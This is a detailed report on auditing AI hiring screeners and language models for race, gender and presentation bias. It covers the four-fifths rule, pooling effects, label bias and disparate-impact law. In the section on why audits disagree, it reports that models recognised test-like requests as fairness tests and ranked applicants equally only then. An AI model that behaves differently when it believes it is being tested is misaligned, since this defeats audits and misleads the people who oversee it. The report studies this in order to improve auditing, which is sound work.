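Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models to counter the bias in their source text, overcorrected, and then brought them closer to neutral. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers did not test it. They included only one model from 2023, and size may matter as much as age. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B favored Black applicants by 3.01 points, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, released four months later, showed no significant gap. An employer therefore can't assume that a newer model is neutral, or that a small model behaves like a large one from the same company.

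### Why audits disagree

Two other audits from late 2026 reached different conclusions. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of its 36 planned comparisons by race or gender showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the data rule out a disadvantage for Black applicants larger than about 0.05 of a place in rankings of four people. The models tested are the most recent commercial ones in any audit described here, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones.

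Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) did find a gender gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions.

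The audits disagree partly because Keita and colleagues mostly used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and partly because the researchers asked the models different questions. A model can favor a group in one answer and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found this in models from 2023 and 2024. Overall, those models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay.

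The studies also used different signs of identity. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only names. In Keita and colleagues' main test, the female and male versions also differed in titles, pronouns and descriptions, such as "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. The researchers then tested the descriptions separately from the names, titles and pronouns, using 300 résumés and four models. Masculine descriptions raised the estimated salary in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns did so in only four. Much of the gap therefore came from language people tend to use about men, which a woman could also use about herself.

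A model may also behave differently when a request looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications under names from different ethnic groups, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on applications of varying quality, which the models described this way only 2% of the time. An audit that forbids ties, as in Castleman and colleagues' forced choices, will record a preference even when a model has almost no reason for one.

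Small mistakes in a test's design can make bias appear where there is none. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when the instruction was reworded. The researchers noticed that the Black names happened to be on weaker applications. After they corrected for this, the difference was 0.01.

More realistic prompts can also reveal differences that simple ones miss. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favor of Black and female candidates. An employer learns most from an audit that uses its own prompt and job adverts and asks for the type of answer the employer will act on.

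A name may still affect an applicant's score when an audit finds no average gap between groups. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found no significant overall difference between Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other surnames. Yet for one version of a software engineer's résumé, the model GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. Such cases are not evidence of bias against a group, because the researchers picked them out afterwards and others went the opposite way, but the lower score would still matter to the applicant who received it.

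### When presentation counts as merit

A language model receives only text, so it can easily mistake good presentation for ability. This matters less when hiring a copywriter, whose job is to write well, than when hiring a nurse or an electrician.

For *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote résumés for 102 invented candidates in 17 occupations and made four new versions of each without changing the facts. One added padding, one turned bullet points into paragraphs, one polished the prose, and one imitated the jumbled text that software can produce when extracting a résumé from a file. Six small open models scored every version separately against a list of the occupation's requirements.

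Changing the presentation altered the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of comparisons between two candidates, depending on the model. The most accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored the stronger candidate higher 78% of the time, but its result changed in 30% of comparisons. Some changes corrected earlier mistakes, and in about a fifth of the pairs the two candidates were equally competent, so a change there did little harm. Larger models may be less affected by presentation.

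Models also tend to prefer their own writing. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés written before chatbots became common. Several models, including GPT-4o, rewrote the opening summary of each résumé, and each model then chose between its own summary and the original. After adjusting for features of the writing such as length, complexity and tone, the major models picked their own version about 84% to 91% of the time, which is about 67 to 82 percentage points more often than they picked the original.

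In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. This gives people who wrote their own an impact ratio of 0.63 to 0.81. However, the models saw only the summaries, and a full résumé gives them more facts to go on. In a separate, more reassuring result, Castleman and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini were not consistently better at judging résumés they had generated themselves.

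A candidate's speaking style can affect the score a language model gives. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) had seven models score pairs of interview answers with the same content, one confident and one containing phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps". The confident answers averaged 3.28 out of 5 and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% less.

The researchers present this as a risk to women, who hedge more. But in the interview study they cite, women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3, a difference of less than 10%. The effect on women as a group is therefore probably much smaller than the gap between the two sets of answers. People who have learned to speak modestly to an interviewer could lose much more.

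*Invisible Filters* (2025) compares how language models score interview transcripts from India and the UK. Even with names and other identifying details removed, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 both gave the Indian transcripts lower scores for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores were 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones. Different people gave the answers, so some of the gap may reflect what they said rather than how they said it.

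### Rewriting a vague prompt

Suppose a company wants an engineer to maintain its internal billing software, and a recruiter asks a language model, "Which of these applicants is the best? We want a passionate self-starter with a strong track record." The model could take "passionate" to mean confident prose, "self-starter" to mean side projects done in free evenings, and "track record" to mean famous employers or a career without gaps.

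After asking the engineering team what the work involves, the recruiter could write this instead:

> Assess this résumé for a job maintaining internal billing software. For each skill below, give 0 if the résumé shows that the person lacks it, 1 for basic use, 2 for independent work and 3 for work that other people relied on. Quote the evidence. If the résumé does not give enough evidence for a score, write "unclear".
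>
> 1. Connecting programs to each other
> 2. Working with databases
> 3. Writing automatic tests
>
> Count paid, unpaid and part-time work equally. Do not consider employers' reputations, gaps between jobs, writing style or layout.

The recruiter would give the model one résumé at a time, so that the order of applicants could not matter, and add up the points outside the model. The recruiter would send a short question to an applicant marked "unclear" instead of rejecting them. The new prompt still contains choices about merit, such as giving the three skills equal weight and favoring people who have had the chance to do work that others relied on. But the engineering team or a rejected applicant can now see those choices and object to them.

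*Using Large Language Models to Support High Volume Application Review* (2026) describes a similar change at an undergraduate research program in the United States, which replaced subjective phrases such as "contagious enthusiasm" with a more detailed rubric. The rubric scores students' statements from 0 to 3 on six points, grouped under passion, clarity of purpose and resilience. Before any model read a statement, fixed requirements had cut about 3,000 applicants to 1,200. These included a minimum grade average of 3.2 and being able to attend the whole program. Precise requirements can exclude people as effectively as vague ones. The attendance requirement, for example, could exclude a capable student with a job or a child.

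### Does rewriting change who gets chosen?

The closest evidence comes from Roy and colleagues, who had four open models judge the same 210 résumés in several ways. The form of the question affected the result. When the researchers removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave it fell from 72 to 59.5 out of 100. When asked only whether to shortlist the person, the model shortlisted both versions every time. An employer with a cut-off of 65 would therefore have rejected the version without the qualifications, even though the same model shortlisted it when asked for a yes or no.

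The models made mistakes even when they had to mark each qualification separately as present, absent or unclear. They reliably detected added qualifications, but the share of removed ones they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rewritten prompt therefore asks for quotations, which a recruiter can check.

When models compared applicants side by side, the order of the applicants affected the choice. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first, and more often when it came second. Vohra and Ravikiran's models instead slightly favored the first applicant in a list of four. A recruiter who has to compare applicants directly should therefore repeat the comparison in a different order.

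Explicit criteria do not remove the effects of style. In Kharchenko and colleagues' study, models given a five-point scoring guide still marked down hedged answers, and in Chen and Xiao's, models given a list of job requirements still changed their decisions when the presentation changed. More specific instructions can help. Xu and colleagues reduced models' preference for their own writing by 17% to 63%, either by telling them to ignore who wrote a résumé or by combining their votes with those of smaller models.

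General appeals to fairness are less reliable. Gerszberg and colleagues told models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion by judging everyone without bias, but this did not consistently reduce differences between men and women. Asking the models for reasons made them 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone. Rephrasing an instruction may have no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran tried two paraphrases of their rating prompt, and neither changed how the models treated Black and white applicants.

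None of these studies compared a vague prompt with explicit criteria on the same real applicants and counted who gained or lost a place. An employer can do this with past applications by running both prompts several times and reading the résumés of everyone whose result changes. If the people who drop out under the vague prompt mostly have career gaps or plain writing, the model's definition of merit includes something the employer never asked for.

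## Testing an objective for exclusion

An employer can rerun its own model, but an auditor without access to it has to start by counting how many people from each group pass.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths guideline

If groups A and B have selection rates $s_A$ and $s_B$, and A has the highest rate of any group, the impact ratio for B is

$$r_B=\frac{s_B}{s_A}.$$

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a benefit that goes to 90% of white applicants and 67% of Black applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 67/90, or 0.74, which is below the regulators' four-fifths guideline of 0.8.

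The four-fifths threshold has no statistical basis. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced it to California guidance from 1972 and found no official explanation for it. By one account, it was a compromise between drafters who wanted 70% and drafters who wanted 90%, and it spared state investigators from statistical tests they had no practical way to run. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC then had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a quick way to pick out the serious ones. The agencies never meant it as a legal definition of discrimination, and a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 or reject the claim when it is below.

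The ratio takes no account of how many people applied, so auditors add a significance test. With $n_A$ and $n_B$ applicants, and $\hat p$ as the selection rate for both groups together, they calculate

$$z=\frac{s_A-s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}.$$

If both groups had the same chance of passing, $z$ would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about one time in 20. The table shows three employers that each select 30% of men and 20% of women.

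| Applicants of each sex | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 0.67 | 5.16 |

Raghavan and Kim use the first two employers to show how unreliable the ratio is in small samples. If the smallest employer had picked one more woman and one fewer man, the guideline would have indicated adverse impact against men. The significance test, however, depends too heavily on sample size. It would miss this gap with 100 applicants of each sex and detect it only with about 145 of each. With 50,000 of each, selection rates of 30% and 29% would give a $z$ of 3.5, although the difference hardly matters.

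The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim compare a process that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and falls below the guideline, although hiring Black applicants at the white rate would add only five hires per thousand Black applicants. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although the same change would add 170. Comparing rejection rates would reverse the results, because the first process rejects both groups at almost the same rate, while the second rejects Black applicants 2.7 times as often as white applicants.

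### How pooling hides a gap

An auditor also has to decide which applications to count together. Suppose a company uses one vendor's software for two jobs. For the first job, 60 of 100 applicants from group A pass and 30 of 100 from group B. For the second, the figures are reversed. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5 and a $z$ of 4.3, which is strong evidence of a gap. But if the auditor combines the jobs, 90 of 200 applicants from each group pass and the ratio is 1.

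Pooling can also create a gap that no individual job has. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from either group and another accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 people in group A apply for the easier job and the other 20 for the harder one, while group B does the reverse, then 68 people from A pass and 32 from B. The pooled ratio of pass rates is 0.47, although both jobs treat the groups alike. Changing the screener would not help, so the auditor should find out why the groups apply for different jobs.

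### Four million applications screened by pymetrics

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real records. The vendor pymetrics gave the researchers data on about 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people submitted between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could not edit or block the research.

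Applicants to these employers played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the job from random profiles in its database. This defined merit as playing the games the way those employees did, and the employer influenced that definition mainly by choosing which employees to include. Applicants who scored at least 0.5 got a recommendation, and a person was unlikely to read the other applications.

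Earlier research by pymetrics staff pooled all the applications and found no gap between groups large enough to concern a regulator. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result from pooled data, then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only when the ratio of the groups' selection rates was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Pooled impact ratio | Positions with enough data to test | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
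|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 10.6% |

The exact figure for Black applicants is 10.62% of positions. These positions attracted many applicants, so they received 25.87% of all applications from Black people (39,986). For Asian applicants the share was 14.74%. If everyone who applied to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

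Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so the figures above are corrected for them. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants is 17.6%. Grouping similar jobs instead of pooling all of them still hid adverse impact in individual positions. When the researchers combined positions into broad occupations, the ratios rose above 0.8 in every case except for Black and Asian applicants in architecture and engineering.

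The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tries to remove bias from every model. In a study pymetrics paid for, outside researchers had inspected seven of its models and found that their training included limits on adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed the models, so they cannot say why the gaps remained. Raghavan and Kim suggest a likely reason. A vendor has to guess who will apply, and a model that selects groups equally in the vendor's test data may not do so among real applicants. For example, a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later, because the applicants are different.

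Bommasani and colleagues also studied people who applied for several positions. Among those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, those figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The researchers compared the results more carefully using the positions' actual rejection rates, and also found significantly more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce.

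One reason the same person could be rejected by several employers is that pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so somebody who played badly once took the same results to the next employer. Companies also shared 42 of the models, and when two companies used the same model, a rejection by one guaranteed a rejection by the other. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues found that rejections by different companies were close to independent in Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment with made-up applications to large US employers.

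To see whether applying more widely would help, the researchers had pymetrics score about 940 applicants with 495 models. Each applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But people apply for only some jobs, and when the simulation limited applicants to jobs that similar people had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for every job below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. An audit of one employer cannot detect whether applicants are being rejected everywhere they apply.

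Missing data on race weakens the study. About 60% of applicants did not state their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 people had done so. They expect this to make them undercount the adverse impact, but the share of positions affected could be higher or lower than they found, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't. The researchers also had no measure of how well applicants would have done the job, so their results identify positions where the objective may be bad but don't establish that it is.

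### Why error rates miss a wrong target

Developers often prefer tests that take merit into account. One test, equal error rates, requires a model to make mistakes equally often for each group, for example by selecting the same share of each group's good workers. Another, calibration, requires that people with the same score perform equally well regardless of group. Both tests use the target variable to determine who counts as a good worker.

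Suppose two groups of 100 applicants each contain 50 good workers, but supervisors recorded only 30 of the 50 in group B as good. A model learns to predict these records perfectly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual good workers | 50 | 50 |
| Good workers according to the records | 50 | 30 |
| People the model selects | 50 | 30 |
| Share of recorded good workers whom it selects | 100% | 100% |
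| Share of its selections who are good workers on record | 100% | 100% |
| Share of actual good workers whom it selects | 100% | 60% |

The model has perfect accuracy, equal error rates and perfect calibration on the records, yet it rejects 20 good workers from group B. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* contains a formula for this distortion. If $T$ is the share of actual good workers selected and $\tilde T$ the share that the records show, then

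$$\tilde T=\kappa T,\qquad \kappa=\frac{\text{actual good workers}}{\text{recorded good workers}},$$

as long as the records are right about everyone selected. For group B, $\kappa$ is 50/30, which turns a true 60% into an apparent 100%. An auditor cannot correct for this, because calculating $\kappa$ requires knowing how many good workers there really are.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes simulations of this problem that Baumann and colleagues first published in 2023. In one, men and women repay loans equally well, but bank clerks are more lenient with men about deadlines, so the records make women look less reliable. The researchers trained a model on the records and gradually strengthened the bias. The model stayed calibrated to the records, but it increasingly underestimated how many women would really repay. Most adjustments based on error rates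 failed because they equalized errors measured against the records. A bank that relied on those records would have judged the model "fair and accurate when it is not".

Equalizing approval rates and hiding applicants' sex from the model did work in this simulation, but neither is a general solution. Equalizing approval rates worked so well partly because the researchers had built in a simple bias that shifted all women's records by the same amount. Hiding sex worked because no other feature revealed it. In a second simulation, where the bias was in a test score used as a feature, hiding group membership made the results less fair because the model could no longer correct for the biased test.

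Biased labels can also exaggerate a gap. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, tested a model that outlines breast tumors on scans. The gap in accuracy between age groups was 0.040, on a scale from 0 to 1, when measured against experts' outlines. It was 0.056 when measured against outlines made by other software, so the flawed labels made the gap look 40% larger. When the researchers trained a model on the software's outlines, the true gap grew to 0.066.

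*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that tests against biased labels mismeasured the true gap between groups in every dataset it examined, and warns that closing the measured gap could widen the true one.

Selection rates do not have this weakness, because they don't depend on the records of who did well. In the example above, the impact ratio is 0.6, which would alert an auditor. But the ratio would also be 0.6 if group B really had only 30 good workers. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to test the objective itself.

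### Comparing people who have the same score

One test of the objective is to take people from different groups with the same score and compare them on a measure of merit that the model was not trained to predict. If $f$ is the model's score and $m$ the other measure, the auditor calculates

$$\Delta(f)=E[m\mid f,B]-E[m\mid f,A].$$

A positive result means that people in group B are better than their scores suggest. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this test by comparing the illnesses of Black and White patients whom the software had scored as equally costly.

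An employer could do the same with its staff. Suppose its screener predicts supervisors' ratings, and the employer also records how often each employee solves a customer's problem on the first call. Among employees who scored between 70 and 79 when they applied, 120 people from group A average 78% and 40 people from group B average 84%. If individual results have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, the gap is 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only five people from group B, the same gap would be 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

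Even a clear gap can have more than one cause. Interviewers may have set a higher bar for group B, so the people they hired were better than others with the same score. The employer can check this by looking at a period when it hired everyone above the cut-off, or by interviewing some applicants at random. The model may also lack a feature that matters for the job and differs between the groups, which can produce a gap even if the ratings are sound.

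The second measure also needs different weaknesses from the first. Otherwise, a result of zero shows only that the two measures agree. At Strategeion, a survey of how well colleagues get along might agree closely with a score for cultural fit, because both give higher scores to people who resemble veterans.

When an employer has no second measure, Raghavan and Kim suggest a weaker check that uses only the training data. The developer fits a separate model for each group and compares them. If people with the same qualifications and experience get an average rating of 70 in one group and 64 in the other, the supervisors may be treating the groups differently. The gap could also reflect a real difference that the recorded features don't capture, and the method is hard to apply to complex models.

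### Retraining on another target

The other test is to train the model on a different target that the employer could also defend, keep the applicants and features the same, and see who enters and leaves the interview list. Suppose 800 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for 100 interviews, and the employer changes the target from supervisors' ratings to problems solved on the first call.

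| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| On the list when the target is ratings | 92 | 8 |
| Leave the list | 28 | 2 |
| Enter the list | 16 | 14 |
| On the list when the target is solved problems | 80 | 20 |

The impact ratio for group B rises from 0.35 to 1. The employer learns more from the applications of the 60 people who enter or leave than from the ratio, because the applications show what each target rewards. If most of those who enter have worked part-time, the supervisors may have been rating presence in the office. The employer should read these applications even if the group totals hardly change, since a new target can replace one kind of person with another inside the same group.

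Retraining a model on different examples also changes its list a little. The employer should therefore first retrain the model several times on the old target, using a different random selection of records each time. If this alone replaces 25 of the 100 people, most of the 30 changes in the table might be noise. But if group B never gets more than 11 places in those runs, the rise to 20 probably comes from the new target.

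Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, ran a controlled experiment similar to this test. They used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as correct and made biased versions by adding an average of $b$ points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's. They then trained a model on each version and compared the applicants each model ranked highest.

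The models did not see a column for sex. They used embeddings, long lists of numbers that software produces to represent a text, and these numbers revealed an applicant's sex almost perfectly. The researchers also rewrote each application with male and then female names, pronouns and similar cues. The expected advantage of the male version was

$$-0.64+2b\times 0.91.$$

If officers had scored men one point too high and women one point too low, the model would therefore have scored the male version 1.18 points higher. The first term shows that a correct target is not enough. Even when trained on the original scores, the model scored the female version 0.64 points higher, although the uncertainty is nearly as large as the difference. The researchers think the embeddings missed something relevant that differs between men and women, so the model used sex as a substitute. They suggest that Amazon's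 penalty for the word "women's" could have had the same cause.

Their remedy was to replace the embeddings with scores on hundreds of expert-written criteria, such as grades in particular courses. This reduced the gap between men and women and improved the quality of the selected applicants. The remedy helps most when the criteria leave out the signs of an applicant's sex that the biased target rewards.

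Retraining cannot show which target is right. An employer could also try many targets and keep the one with the most convenient ratio, so it should decide beforehand which targets fit its stated aim. If every target comes from the same personnel records, they may all miss people like Hara, whose strengths don't appear in those records.

### People whom the tests leave out

Small groups are the hardest to test. Suppose a company passes 40% of applicants and rejects all six who use a wheelchair. If each had a 40% chance of passing, the company would still reject all six about 5% of the time, so even rejecting everyone in a group this small is barely distinguishable from bad luck. An auditor can combine several years of applications, or follow individual cases as Strategeion's engineers did with Hara's.

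Auditors who compare men with women, and then Black with white applicants, can repeat the pooling mistake. Suppose equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men apply. If 60% of Black men and white women pass but only 30% of Black women and white men do, both comparisons give a pass-rate ratio of 1. Checking every combination of traits would reveal the gap, but each sample would be smaller.

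Many audits omit groups because nobody has recorded who belongs to them. Bommasani and colleagues reported adverse impact only by race. The form offered US racial categories, although many applicants lived elsewhere and London was the most common city. Data on race may become scarcer in the United States, where the Trump administration wants to end a 60-year-old requirement for large employers to report the makeup of their workforce each year, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Those reports cover employees rather than applicants, so they cannot replace an audit of a screener, but they can show that an employer's workforce is very different from its competitors'.

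The tests so far leave out people who never apply. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups could do a job. An advert that requires evening work attracts 500 people from one group and 100 from the other, and the screener passes 20% of each. The impact ratio among applicants is 1, but the first group gets 100 interviews and the second gets 20. Conversely, if an employer advertises widely and attracts many beginners from an underrepresented group, its ratio may fall even though more members of the group get jobs.

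The Uniform Guidelines recognize both problems, and courts sometimes compare an employer's staff with the local population. Choosing that population is difficult. Watkins and Chen give the example of firefighters in Brooklyn, whom an auditor could compare with the residents of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Raghavan and Kim point out that when software searches a database and recommends ten people who never applied, the pool could be everyone in the database, everyone in the industry or only people with suitable qualifications. A vendor can choose whichever pool gives the best ratio.

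### Are bias audits a ritual?

Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that bias audits have become a ritual. Vendors of hiring software advertise that their products pass, but as far as he knows, none has let independent researchers test whether they predict job performance. In one of the few outside tests, the video-interview tool Retorio gave a candidate a much higher score after someone digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to the video.

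A worthless product can pass an audit of selection rates because, as Raghavan and Kim note, a model that picks people at random selects every group at the same rate. Narayanan thinks such a product still does harm, because it makes people perform for a machine to get work. He adds that employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as retail and call-center work, so the burden falls on poorer people. Testing one system at a time cannot show this uneven burden.

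Vendors can also set up a model or its test data to pass the audit. Raghavan and Kim describe how a vendor could add well-qualified members of a group to its test data, or use a dataset too small for any gap between groups to be statistically significant. It could also choose a cut-off at which the groups pass at equal rates, even though one group ranks lower among those who pass. Recruiters who start at the top of the list would still favor the other group.

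The US Justice Department has a different objection to the guidelines, which it says pressured employers into racial discrimination. In an opinion of 9 June, its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's reading of the law on job discrimination, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. An employer that fears a low ratio might choose people by race to raise it. This risk is a good reason not to treat 0.8 as a target, but a weaker reason not to use the ratio to decide what to investigate.

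The EEOC is preparing to withdraw the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. National Law Review reports that the agency planned a final decision for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) argues that employers should continue to monitor selection rates because withdrawing the guidelines would not end their liability for disparate impact.

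The tests are worth keeping whatever happens to the guidelines. Counting who passes takes little work, and biased supervisors cannot distort the count. Raghavan and Kim add that a low ratio makes an employer explain its choice and encourages developers to look for an equally accurate model that excludes fewer people. Such models often exist. Bommasani and colleagues found the gaps at pymetrics's clients using only selection rates and a significance test, once they looked at each position separately. Narayanan's criticism applies mainly to audits that rely on these tests alone, and he regards measures of fairness as useful warnings.

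Raghavan and Kim also want vendors to report how well a model predicts its target, whether it predicts equally well for every group, and whether the same score corresponds to the same outcome in each group. These measures would expose a model that assigns scores at random, but none of them tests whether the target is right. Their proposal that vendors document how they defined the target and where the data came from is at least as important, because outsiders need this information to test the objective. They also argue that passing an audit should not protect a company from later claims of discrimination, since such protection would give it a reason to manipulate the test.

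## Justifying an objective and comparing it with alternatives

An audit can show that a screener passes few people from one group, but the employer may still have a good reason for using it. Furniture movers have to lift heavy things, so a lifting test can be fair even if more men than women pass. The same test would be hard to defend for hiring a receptionist. US law on disparate impact offers a method for distinguishing these cases that designers can use even when a lawsuit is unlikely.

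### Three questions from US law

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate-impact claims in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, according to Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. In 1991 Congress added them to Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. An applicant can therefore challenge a neutral rule for its effects, without proving that the employer intended to discriminate.

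The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), a ruling in a lawsuit against the software company Workday, states that an applicant must first show that a specific practice or criterion causes a significant disparity for a protected group. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying another practice that would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer people.

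Suppose the moving company requires applicants to lift 40 kilograms, and 60% of men and 20% of women succeed, an impact ratio of 0.33. The job does involve lifting, as the company points out, but its crews put anything over 25 kilograms on a trolley. If the test used 25 kilograms instead, 90% of men and 65% of women would pass, a ratio of 0.72. The lighter test serves the job just as well, so the company would struggle to defend the heavier one. It would not have to equalize the pass rates, because the remaining gap comes from lifting that the work requires.

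### Asking the questions about a target variable

An AI screener has two things to justify, the model and the target it predicts.

| Question | Asked about the model | Asked about the target |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a disparity? | Does one group pass less often? | Does one group have fewer good labels? |
| Is it job-related and necessary? | Do the scores predict the label? | Does the label record something the job needs? |
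| Is there a less exclusionary alternative? | Would other features predict the label as well? | Would another label serve the same need as well? |

A model can satisfy the middle column while its target fails the last one. If somebody had sued Strategeion, its engineers could have shown a real statistical link between playing sport and a good label. Almost any screener can produce such a link, because training is designed to find them. The company would still have had to explain why resembling its veterans mattered for writing software.

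Legal scholars have proposed a standard, the input accountability test, that starts with the target. The employer first has to show that the target itself is a legitimate need of the business. It then checks whether each feature penalizes members of a protected group who do as well on the target as everyone else. With $x$ for the feature and $t$ for the target, it fits

$$x=a+bt+e,$$

where $e$ is the part of the feature that the target does not explain. The feature passes if $e$ is unrelated to membership of the group.

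Punctuality is a legitimate target when hiring a receptionist who has to open an office at eight, and an employer might use commuting distance to predict it. But among people who are late equally often, members of one group might live 14 kilometers away on average, and everyone else 8 kilometers. Using distance would then count against punctual members of the first group, so the employer should drop it even though it helps to predict lateness. For a translator who works from home at any hour, the employer would have no reason to consider distance, because the job doesn't require arriving on time.

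This is a stricter standard than predictive accuracy, and it requires justification at the point where most mistakes in target choice happen. But it has practical limits. It depends on an honest record of the target, so if a supervisor writes down one group's late arrivals and overlooks another's, a biased feature can pass. If a screener uses 1,000 harmless features, about 50 would fail by chance at the usual 5% significance level. And a language model that reads a whole résumé has no list of features to check one by one.

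### What a less exclusionary objective costs

Employers often expect a less exclusionary objective to reduce performance, but the usual way of measuring that reduction favors whichever objective they already use.

Let $V_m(t)$ be the average result, on measure $m$, of the people whom the best possible rule for target $t$ would select. If every rule uses the same information and selects the same number of people, then

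$$V_m(m)\ \ge\ V_m(t)\quad\text{for every target }t.$$

The left side is by definition the highest average on $m$ that any rule can reach. An employer that judges a new target by the old one will therefore never find an improvement, however poor the old target was.

The earlier example of a written test and an interview shows how much this can matter. One set of weights was best if task performance counted for 90% of good work, and the other was best if it counted for only 20%. Helpfulness and other contextual performance made up the rest. The table shows how many standard deviations above the higher-scoring group's average the people hired from that group perform when the top 20% of the group pass.

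| Weight on test / interview | Impact ratio | Gain if task performance counts for 90% | Gain if it counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 / 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.18 / 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Under the first definition of good work, switching to the less exclusionary weights loses the company about a quarter of what it gained by selecting people at all, but under the second, it raises that gain by about 30%. Two managers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the switch involves a trade-off.

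The hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed contain a real example of this reversal. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients. It cut the selected patients' share of all costs by more than a quarter but raised their share of all chronic conditions by about 40%. Anyone who looked only at costs would have seen the change as a large loss, although the program existed to help sick people.

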